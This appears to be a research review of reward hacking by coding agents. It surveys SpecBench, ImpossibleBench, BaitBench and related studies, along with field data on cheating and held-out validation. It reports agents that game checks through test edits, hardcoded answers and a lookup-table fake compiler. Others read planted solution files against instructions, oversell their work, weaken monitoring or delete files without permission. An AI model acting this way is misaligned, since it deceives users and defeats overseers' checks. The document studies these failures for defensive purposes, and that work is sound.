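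None of the three searches was consistently best. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three. All four of SpecBench's authors work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE and uses a version of it in production (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). Any effect of this interest on the comparison is hard to see in the results.

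More steps did not remove the gap. It started small for Codex and Claude Code and clearly increased later in the search. The typical gap also grew over a long run with AIDE and linear refinement. It stayed flatter with Autoresearch but did not reach zero.

### SQL features that pass singly and fail together

Most of the failures that Zhao's team inspected were problems of combination. One of the tasks is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A query like this one asks for every department with more than ten employees:

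```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The `JOIN` attaches each employee's department to the employee's row. `GROUP BY` then collects the rows by department name, and `HAVING` drops the groups with ten employees or fewer.

Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each of these features. The joining code passes its visible test because it returns the right combined rows, and the grouping code passes because its test groups a single table by one of that table's own columns. But in the combined query, the grouping code cannot find the department's name, because the two pieces share no record of which columns exist after the join. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out tests.

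This is ordinary overfitting, like the extra branch in the median program, and Zhao's team say the agent did not do it deliberately. Another round of the loop does not help, because every test the agent can run already passes. To fix the fault, the agent would have to try combined queries unprompted, or design the program from the start around a shared description of the data.

### A search that preferred a lookup table to a compiler

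On the C compiler task, Codex produced a program that looks up stored outputs instead of compiling code. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When the fake compiler receives a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the text, looks it up in the table and emits code that prints the stored output. The fake compiler passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

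Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out tests. AIDE ranks candidates by visible score, so it chose the lookup table, and Autoresearch would have made the same choice.

Such exploits were rare in SpecBench, but, as in the probability model, each further attempt is another chance for one to occur. Ranking by visible score makes this worse because the loop can discard a partly working program in favour of a false pass, as well as stopping at the first one.

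### Adding combined tests to the visible suite

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding such tests should help. Zhao's team tried two larger visible suites. One added tests that combined features, and the other added those plus combined tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The held-out tests stayed the same.

On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

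The team suggest that the compiler agent struggled with a larger set of tests with conflicting requirements for closely connected code. But a struggling agent should also fail more visible tests, which would narrow the gap unless the held-out score fell even further. The result may also be due to chance. The gap ranged from 0 to 99 points across AIDE runs on this task, so one lookup table more or less could change the average a lot.

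For the tasks where the gap hardly moved, the team's explanation is that the combinations are hard to build. The same objection applies, since a program that can't handle combinations but wasn't fitted to the visible tests should now lose points on both suites. Hard combinations may still explain part of the result, because the single-feature tests remained in the visible suite and would have kept such a program's score up there. The rest looks more like fitting to the particular combinations the agent could see.

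### What nobody tested in Claude's C compiler

Zhao's team also tested the C compiler that Carlini's 16 agents had written over nearly 2,000 sessions, using $20,000 of computing. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests for C compilers and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out tests, a difference of 14.5 points.

Almost all of the roughly 50 failures occurred because Carlini's compiler accepted invalid programs, which a C compiler has to reject. 61 of the held-out tests check for this. The compiler accepted a program that defined the same variable twice, one that passed three values to a function that takes two, and one that used `break`, the command for leaving a loop, outside a loop. It passed more than 97 per cent of the tests on valid programs that combined several features.

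According to Zhao's team, the compiler's development relied on the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers. The tests check that valid programs give the right output, but none checks that an invalid program produces an error, so a compiler can pass them all without ever rejecting an invalid program.

Carlini's agents had not seen either of SpecBench's suites, so the 14.5 points measure how much the agents' own tests missed, and probably understate it. Of the 299 "held-out" tests, 150 come from the torture suite. If the compiler passes all 150, as the team report for the whole suite, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66 per cent.

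Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tested the compiler on examples of rarely used features and found the same weakness. The post instead blames the model's training data, which consists largely of code that compiles and so contains few of the errors that a compiler has to report. Both explanations can be true. The training data may be why Claude left out the error checks, but even a handful of invalid programs in the test suite would have exposed the omission.

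The compiler also makes mistakes on valid programs, even though it passed more than 97 per cent of SpecBench's combined tests. Regehr (2026) cites a trial in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another.

Zhao's team conclude that even careful development under human guidance leaves such gaps. They say Claude wrote the compiler under continuous human supervision, whereas Carlini describes agents working "without active human intervention". The case is good evidence that a large, respected test suite can miss a whole category of requirements, but we can learn little from it about what a person reading the code would have caught.

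### More steps on the same task

SpecBench grew out of an earlier study by the same team, which appears as an appendix to the paper. The earlier study gives better evidence about loop length because it followed agents for 100 steps on tasks where they always started from working code and tried to improve a score.

In the first part, agents sped up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The hidden test measured how fast a whole AI model trained using that kernel. In the second part, agents worked on ten hard optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, and saw their score on only a few of the test cases. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score had improved on the original and the hidden score had not.

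By this definition, 73.8 per cent of the kernel results and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm results counted as reward hacking. For the kernels, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. Most real improvements came early, and later steps mainly added improvements that existed only in the visible score.

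Some of these cases were exploits, such as a kernel that skips calculations needed for training. Others may have been real speedups that made little difference to training. If an operation takes up 2 per cent of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by 1 per cent, which can easily be lost in measurement noise. The definition counts such a speedup as reward hacking too. This still matters to anyone running the loop, because the score would rise for 90 more steps with little benefit.

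The team tried to reduce the problem by having the model review its own search. They showed it the history of code changes and scores, asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and added any warning to later prompts. The table shows the share of results they classed as reward hacking.

| When the model reviewed its search | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
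| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two settings helped with the kernels, but there is no obvious reason why reviews after 15 per cent of steps should work when reviews after 10 or 20 per cent do not. The best setting for the kernels was the worst for the algorithms. A review adds no new tests, so the model has to detect the problem from the same misleading scores.

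Newer models are not much better at judging finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge whether implementations were correct. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao's team treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. The four compilers below show why that is doubtful.

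| C compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that fails everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Codex's real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Carlini's compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |

The gap can be used to identify the lookup table clearly, but ranking the other three programs by the gap puts the useless one first and the best one last. The held-out score is a better guide to which program to use.

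By the same arithmetic, the gap can widen over time while a program improves. A program that passes 40 per cent of the visible tests and 30 per cent of the held-out tests has a gap of 10 points. If more work raises these figures to 100 and 60 per cent, the gap grows to 40 points even though the program passes twice as many held-out tests. Zhao's team plot the gap at each step but not the held-out score, so a widening gap does not establish that the later steps made the programs worse.

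The larger gaps on larger projects have a similar problem, because large programs are also harder to build. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had agents translate 21 existing programs into another programming language without showing them any tests, so the agents could not have fitted their code to the tests. Their average pass rate on the hidden tests still fell from 91.3 per cent on programs under 10,000 lines to 15.3 per cent on programs over 50,000. On the largest programs the agents often stopped early. Codex, for example, wrote 1,059 lines to replace a website generator of 122,000 lines.

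SpecBench has no comparable condition in which agents receive the specification but no visible tests, so it can't show whether optimising for the visible tests raised or lowered the held-out scores. The visible tests may well have helped by making agents attempt every feature, which Li's agents often failed to do.

Larger projects also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. If an agent gets 5 per cent of requests wrong, it will complete only 36 per cent of such chains without an error (0.95^20), even if it is as reliable on the last request as on the first. The agents completed 39 per cent without an error. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a position paper on long tasks, recommends making this kind of comparison before blaming poor results on the length of a task. Without it,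 a success rate that falls as tasks get longer is "evidence about deployment, not about mechanism".

Project size and loop length are also separate variables. The 27 points per tenfold increase in size come from comparing different programs, and larger programs did not necessarily get more steps. SpecBench's tree searches usually took two to four hours, which is ample for a JSON parser but very little for an operating-system kernel. The evidence about extra rounds comes from following the same tasks over time, as in the kernel study.

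### When more rounds help

Other experiments found that extra rounds improve code. Li's team ran a small preliminary trial in which Claude Code worked on ten programs for five sessions, each starting afresh from the code the previous one had left. The average share of hidden tests passed rose from 66.6 to 77.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from `tokei`, a tool that counts lines of code, which went from 7.6 to 96.4 per cent when the agent fixed one critical bug. The other nine programs gained 2.4 points on average. More rounds evidently help when a nearly finished program has one serious fault. They did little for large programs the agent had barely begun, such as a task manager that went from 19.9 to 21.1 per cent.

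The agent in that trial had no test results to work from. In experiments by Cuadron and Gupta, a program sent the agent only the message "verification failed" whenever its work failed hidden tests, and allowed it one attempt at a repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent on average. The message gives the agent no answers to copy, but also little information about what to fix. With two of the models, the researchers repeated the message for up to eight rounds, and no round after the fourth repaired more than another 3 per cent of the failures. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the message alone.

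Repairs had a cost, too. The share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points.

The kind of fault the feedback describes also matters. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten rounds on 32 difficult programming puzzles. After a wrong answer, the model saw the input, the expected output and its own output. Models that reason step by step before answering kept improving over the ten rounds, while the others levelled off after one or two. In Python, 83 per cent of crashes led to a version that passed more tests in the next round, compared with 34 per cent of wrong answers. An error message usually points to the faulty line, while a wrong answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the program.

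Each puzzle had several hundred tests, so hardcoding one answer at a time would not have got a model far in ten rounds. On one puzzle, o4-mini failed a test because its program considered too few candidate solutions. The model widened the range, failed another test, widened the range again and then passed them all. With only two tests, a much narrower patch might have been enough to pass.

Continuing to revise after the check passes can break correct programs. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested very small models, with one to three billion parameters, on short Python exercises. In one setup, the first draft solved 69 of 164 exercises. Up to three rounds of revision raised this to 99 when the loop stopped at the first pass. When the loop kept revising after a pass, every round did more harm than good, and the model broke 43 of the 69 programs that had been right at the start. A model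 specialised in code broke 19 of 132. These figures come from single runs, and the tests that stopped the loop also graded the result, so any false passes would have counted as successes.

Stopping at the first pass is therefore better than asking a weak model to change working code for no reason, but not necessarily better than looking for new faults. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote tests for a missing function, wrote the function, and then revised for up to ten rounds. When its tests passed, the agent received a suggestion to strengthen them. The table gives the share of 455 functions that passed the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw.

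| Model | One round | More rounds, only the code may change | More rounds, tests may change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.9% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.5% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

The extra rounds gained at most about 3 percentage points when the tests were fixed, and between 5 and 14 when the agent could also improve the tests. DeepSeek often kept working after its first tests had passed, and it gained the most. The fixed tests were the agent's own first drafts, and some were wrong, so good tests written by a person would probably have done better. Even when the agent could change the tests, gains levelled off after six or seven rounds, and most of the functions that were still wrong passed the agent's own final tests.

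The remaining choice is which score decides what the loop keeps. In the study by Srikanth and colleagues, a program repeatedly rewrote the code of an AIDE agent and kept only the rewrites that did better on hidden evaluations. The team then tried the original and final agents on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the selection. They tested for reward hacking by checking whether a faster kernel also sped up the training of a whole model. By this test, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent, or from about 21 to 12 of 38 cases. Selection by hidden scores may have caused the drop, but the final agent's prompts also included a reminder that hidden data would decide its score, and the team could not tell which of the changes was responsible.

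## Experiments and records of deliberate cheating

Codex's fake C compiler, which looked up stored outputs, is hard to explain as an honest mistake, but most false passes could be careless or deliberate. To find out which, researchers can write tests that a program can pass only by cheating, plant a shortcut and record whether the agent uses it, or read the reasoning the agent writes as it works.

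### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests for existing benchmark tasks to contradict the specification. If a test requires *f*(2) to be 4, a "one-off" change makes it require 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so the program has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They made 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the developers' own fix failed the altered tests.

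The agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failures. Zhong and colleagues told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for them. A few made comparisons succeed regardless of the values, or had the program count its calls so that it could return a different output for the same input the second time. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

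Every pass violates the specification, but the agent may not know this. An agent that sees one unexpected value in a test may conclude that it has misread the task. In one case, the task was to stop Django using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and called it backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Conflicting tests are better evidence of deliberate cheating, because no reading of a specification lets one input give two different answers. GPT-5's 54 per cent pass rate on those tests is therefore a safer estimate of how often it knowingly cheats than its 76 per cent rate on tests with a single altered value. However, the lower rate may also reflect that conflicting tests are harder to satisfy.

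### A shortcut in the data

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data and leaves the tests unchanged. The agent gets a table with 50 columns of numbers and has to predict one more value for each row. It works in a loop like Autoresearch, keeping each change that improves its score on a fixed public test set, until its time runs out. A second test set stays hidden. Each of seven agents had 180 runs, covering ten variants of each combination of three kinds of task, three table sizes and two prompts.

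In one kind of task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer:

target = part predictable from the columns + a constant for that customer + noise

The public test rows come from the same customers as the training rows, so an agent can estimate the constant by averaging a customer's known targets. The hidden rows come from new customers, who have no known targets to average. In another kind of task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows with the same targets. In the last kind, coin flips set the labels, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

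Two language models judged the runs and on average classed 57.1 per cent as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the customer task, 72.5 per cent on the near-copies and 16.3 per cent on the coin flips. Of the seven agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1 per cent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 per cent, partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

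These rates cover not only deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to also count "ordinary optimization" that happens to fail on the hidden data. Averaging a customer's past values is also a sensible method if the program will keep serving the same customers, and agents given the basic prompt had not been told otherwise. The other prompt included a validity rule against this kind of overlap, so the rate under that rule, 54.0 per cent, is more informative, but it still includes honest overfitting.

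The agents' written output gives some evidence of whether they cheated knowingly. For six of the seven agents, another judge found awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 per cent of the runs that both judges had classed as hacking. But this includes runs in which the agent described the shortcut as a good idea. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a success in 77.9 per cent of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 per cent and submitted the result anyway, which is much stronger evidence that it knowingly exploited the shortcut.

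### Answers left in the workspace

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, detected cheating without using judges. They put a folder with the reference solution and the grading tests in the agent's workspace for the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, which tests coding and other command-line work. A program logged every access to those files. It detects no other kind of cheating, so they treat the cheating rates they measured as lower bounds.

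The team ran five models with five different prompts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a possible leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
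| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The "no warning" column is weak evidence of dishonesty. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as an instruction to agents not to explore it, but the note they print is only an explanation of what the files are for. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the files, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them.

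The evidence of intent is stronger where the prompt was more specific. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it ran the files instead, reasoning that running them was not reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the vague warning, considered whether the reference solution was a forbidden exploit and concluded that copying it was valid problem-solving.

Roth and colleagues also ran the other four models on two benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2 per cent in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated more often than the other three on the planted files and less often than them on the contradictory tests. How often a model cheats evidently depends on the kind of shortcut available.

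### Searching for an answer that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to remove shortcuts and recorded whether coding agents still looked for them. Gui deleted every later version of the code, blocked the network and made the workspace read-only. Nine models each tried 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

All eight models in the main comparison, all from Chinese companies, searched for an existing fix on at least some tasks. They typically started with honest work. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for a later version, then the version-control system's internal storage, and then the rest of the disk. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be somewhere in the project's files. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did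 nothing suspicious on 19 of the 20 tasks. On the remaining task, a build problem, it inspected installed packages, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

Gui reports that the attempts clustered on the hardest tasks. No model made one when correcting an email address in a copyright notice or adding a file type to a list. But Gui measured difficulty by how much the scores varied between runs, and a task that every run fails has no variation, so the finding is about tasks that models can sometimes solve. Gui's categories are also broad enough to include listing the installed libraries, which a programmer might do for good reasons.

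### Whether repeated feedback and difficulty raise the rate

Of these four studies, only ImpossibleBench compared agents with and without repeated feedback. Letting agents submit several times raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, so repeated feedback increased cheating and honest solutions by similar amounts.

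All the BaitBench agents worked in a loop, so the results can't show what the loop contributed. Terminal Bench agents got no feedback from the planted tests unless they ran them. Half of the first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of a run, probably when agents first looked around, which does not suggest that they gave in after many failures. Gui's agents started searching after their own efforts stalled, although they could not run any tests.

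Studies seem to conflict on whether agents cheat more on harder tasks. On Terminal Bench, agents accessed the planted files more often on harder tasks, with difficulty defined by Roth and colleagues as how long models took to solve a task honestly. BaitBench did not vary difficulty directly, but more data makes honest patterns easier to learn, and the rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 per cent with 100,000. The customer task did not follow this trend. In ImpossibleBench, however, agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier.

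Difficulty probably had a different effect in ImpossibleBench because none of its tasks had an honest solution. A harder task made cheating harder without making honesty less attractive, since an agent has to understand the code to get round its tests, and the benchmark counts only attempts that succeed. In the other experiments, a harder task made honest work take more effort but left the shortcut as easy as before.

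Thaman (2026) tested this explanation most directly in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, giving 13 models multi-step jobs, such as processing data or searching logs, in which shortcuts were available but unnecessary. An agent might find precomputed answers in a nearby file, or invent results for a step that the grader did not check properly. Harder versions of the jobs required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models took shortcuts more often in the harder versions, with the rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

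Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven and found more exploits in longer chains. Some increase is inevitable, because each extra step is another chance to cheat. But the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first one the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Losing the ability to check its own work may matter more than the length of the chain.

### What written reasoning can establish

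In models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of the exploits. Most of the examples read like ordinary decisions about efficiency. One agent noticed a folder of metadata and reasoned that checking it first would be faster than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. This shows that the agent chose the shortcut, but not that it thought the shortcut was wrong.

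Occasionally the evidence is plainer. In *Tmax* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning had to break a cipher and instead read the secret key from the program's internals. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this, and then submitted it. (The grader gave it no credit.)

A model that doesn't mention cheating, or denies it, may still have cheated. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, for instance by searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and adds that reading the models' reasoning did not reveal every case. Most of the models would not admit cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model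 the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

### How training can supply the habit

Reinforcement learning is itself a long loop against fixed checks. A grader (often a set of tests) scores each of a very large number of attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A false pass earns the same reward as a correct solution, so training strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. The model can then repeat that behaviour on new tasks, so the damage can spread beyond the single bad program that a coding loop would leave.

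Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 1 per cent of its attempts at hard tasks. The shortcut passes 80 per cent of the time, and honest work passes 20 per cent. If training makes the model imitate its passing attempts, the shortcut's share of attempts grows to about 4 per cent after one round and 72 per cent after four. On easy tasks, where honest work might pass 90 per cent of the time, the shortcut would slowly disappear. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also favour whatever scores best.

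Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples of good answers, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning starting from the base model, did so in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. But the models differ in all their training after the base stage, so Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning alone.

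The exact rates are also doubtful. Thaman describes ten instances per task family with six steps each, or 60 observations per family. The smallest possible rate above zero would then be 1.7 per cent, yet V3's rates for the four families are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. This discrepancy probably doesn't change which model has the higher rate, because the gap between the two is large.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily teach a model to exploit checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their wider training for safety and helpfulness. Whether a model learns to exploit checks seems to depend on what the training rewards and what else it includes.

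A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show a change in motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training:

1. They made two copies of the same version.
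2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A model that ignored what the grader rewards would have no reason to be less honest when the grader rewards finished tasks.

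The team found a similar trend with trivial preferences about coding style. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more, while their responses to those of users and leadership changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. This is still better evidence than written reasoning, because the researchers changed the belief and measured the effect. On related tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

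Gui goes further and calls the search for existing fixes a "learned shortcut" that models picked up from training tasks that accidentally contained the answers. This would explain why different models search in similar ways, and why they keep searching when there is nothing to find. But Gui did not examine any model's training, and models may have learned the habit from human programmers, who also look for existing fixes when they are stuck.

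### Prompts and rules against cheating

Telling an agent to "pass all tests" gives it a reason to cheat when the tests are wrong. With that wording, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of the ImpossibleBench puzzles whose tests contradicted the specification. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to stop and report contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's fell from over 85 to 33 per cent. The wording mattered much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66 per cent with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a stricter one.

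Cheating fell when the team let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A coding loop could offer the same option by treating a report of a faulty test as a valid reason to stop.

In the Terminal Bench experiment, the vague warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the five models accessed the forbidden files, but Gemini accessed them more often. Naming the forbidden files brought the rate close to zero, but developers can only do that for shortcuts they already know about.

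BaitBench's validity rule lowered the average rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose. Agents reward hacked in 56 per cent of runs whether or not they were asked to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Perhaps the rule worked poorly because recognising that a statistical method is wrong even though it keeps raising the score is harder than not opening a folder.

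Changing the environment is often more reliable than changing the prompt. Thaman restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the grader, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent with almost no loss in completed tasks. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that handled the test cases specially.

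### Cheating in ordinary use

Laboratory rates don't measure how often agents cheat at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Zhang looked for overselling, in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

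Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own sessions, or about 1 per cent overall. Weakened monitoring occurred in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

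Agents cheat less often in real sessions than in the laboratory largely because they have fewer opportunities. In every ImpossibleBench task, the agent must either fail or cheat, while most real tasks have an honest solution and no answer key within reach. If an agent cheated on half of all contradictory tasks but met one in only 2 per cent of its sessions, it would cheat in 1 per cent of sessions. In real sessions, a user may also step in before the agent cheats.

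The studies also measure different things. Zhang's figures leave out milder cases, and they concern what agents told users, not whether the code was right. An agent that overfits its code to the tests and honestly reports that they pass would not count, so the field rate does not estimate how many false passes users receive. The two sets of sessions also involved different people, tasks and models, so we can't tell from the field rate why they differ so much.

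Collections of complaints can't show how often agents cheat. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which a classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident.

### Whether the newest models cheat less

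In December 2026, news reports such as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

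GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 had 50.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0 per cent, so other companies' models can also have low rates.

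An outside company gave every model the same private scenarios, so the comparison is good evidence that current models differ enormously in how often they cheat and that a low rate is achievable. But the scenarios cover much more than coding against tests. In one described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

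A low cheating rate on these scenarios may not carry over to a loop with a faulty check. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 cheated on at most 2 per cent of one benchmark and at least 78 per cent of another. A model that never cheats can still pass a check with a wrong solution through luck or overfitting, which Gray Swan's benchmark was not designed to measure.

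## Held-out validation: what it catches and how feedback wears it out

Held-out tests can expose any kind of false pass, but only while the agent gets no feedback from them. That seldom lasts long, because when a solution fails these tests, the obvious way to get it fixed is to tell the agent what went wrong.

### Three uses for the same tests

Suppose a team hides 200 tests from its coding agent and runs them once, after the agent has finished, to record the score. No decision depends on the result, so the score is a fair estimate of how the program will do on inputs of the same kind. If the program passes 180 of 200 randomly chosen tests, its true pass rate is probably within about four percentage points of 90 per cent.

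The team could also use the tests to accept or reject a finished solution. The agent gets no feedback from the tests, so they affect which code the team uses but not how the agent writes it. The risk that a wrong solution passes by luck grows only in proportion to the number of solutions the team tries.

Finally, the team could send the hidden test results back to the agent so that it can revise its code. The loop then ends only when the hidden tests pass too, so they become part of the completion check and are no longer held out, even though the agent has never read them. Every program that finishes the loop will pass them all and have a held-out gap of zero, whether or not it is correct.

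The second use easily turns into the third, because a team that restarts the agent after each rejection is giving it feedback, even if the only information in each rejection is that the attempt failed.

### How feedback weakens the guarantee

Feedback weakens held-out validation more when the agent learns more from each result. Suppose the 200 hidden tests are random draws from the inputs the program will receive. If the agent writes a program before learning anything about the tests, and the program is wrong on 5 per cent of those inputs, it passes all 200 tests with probability 0.95^200, or about 0.000035.

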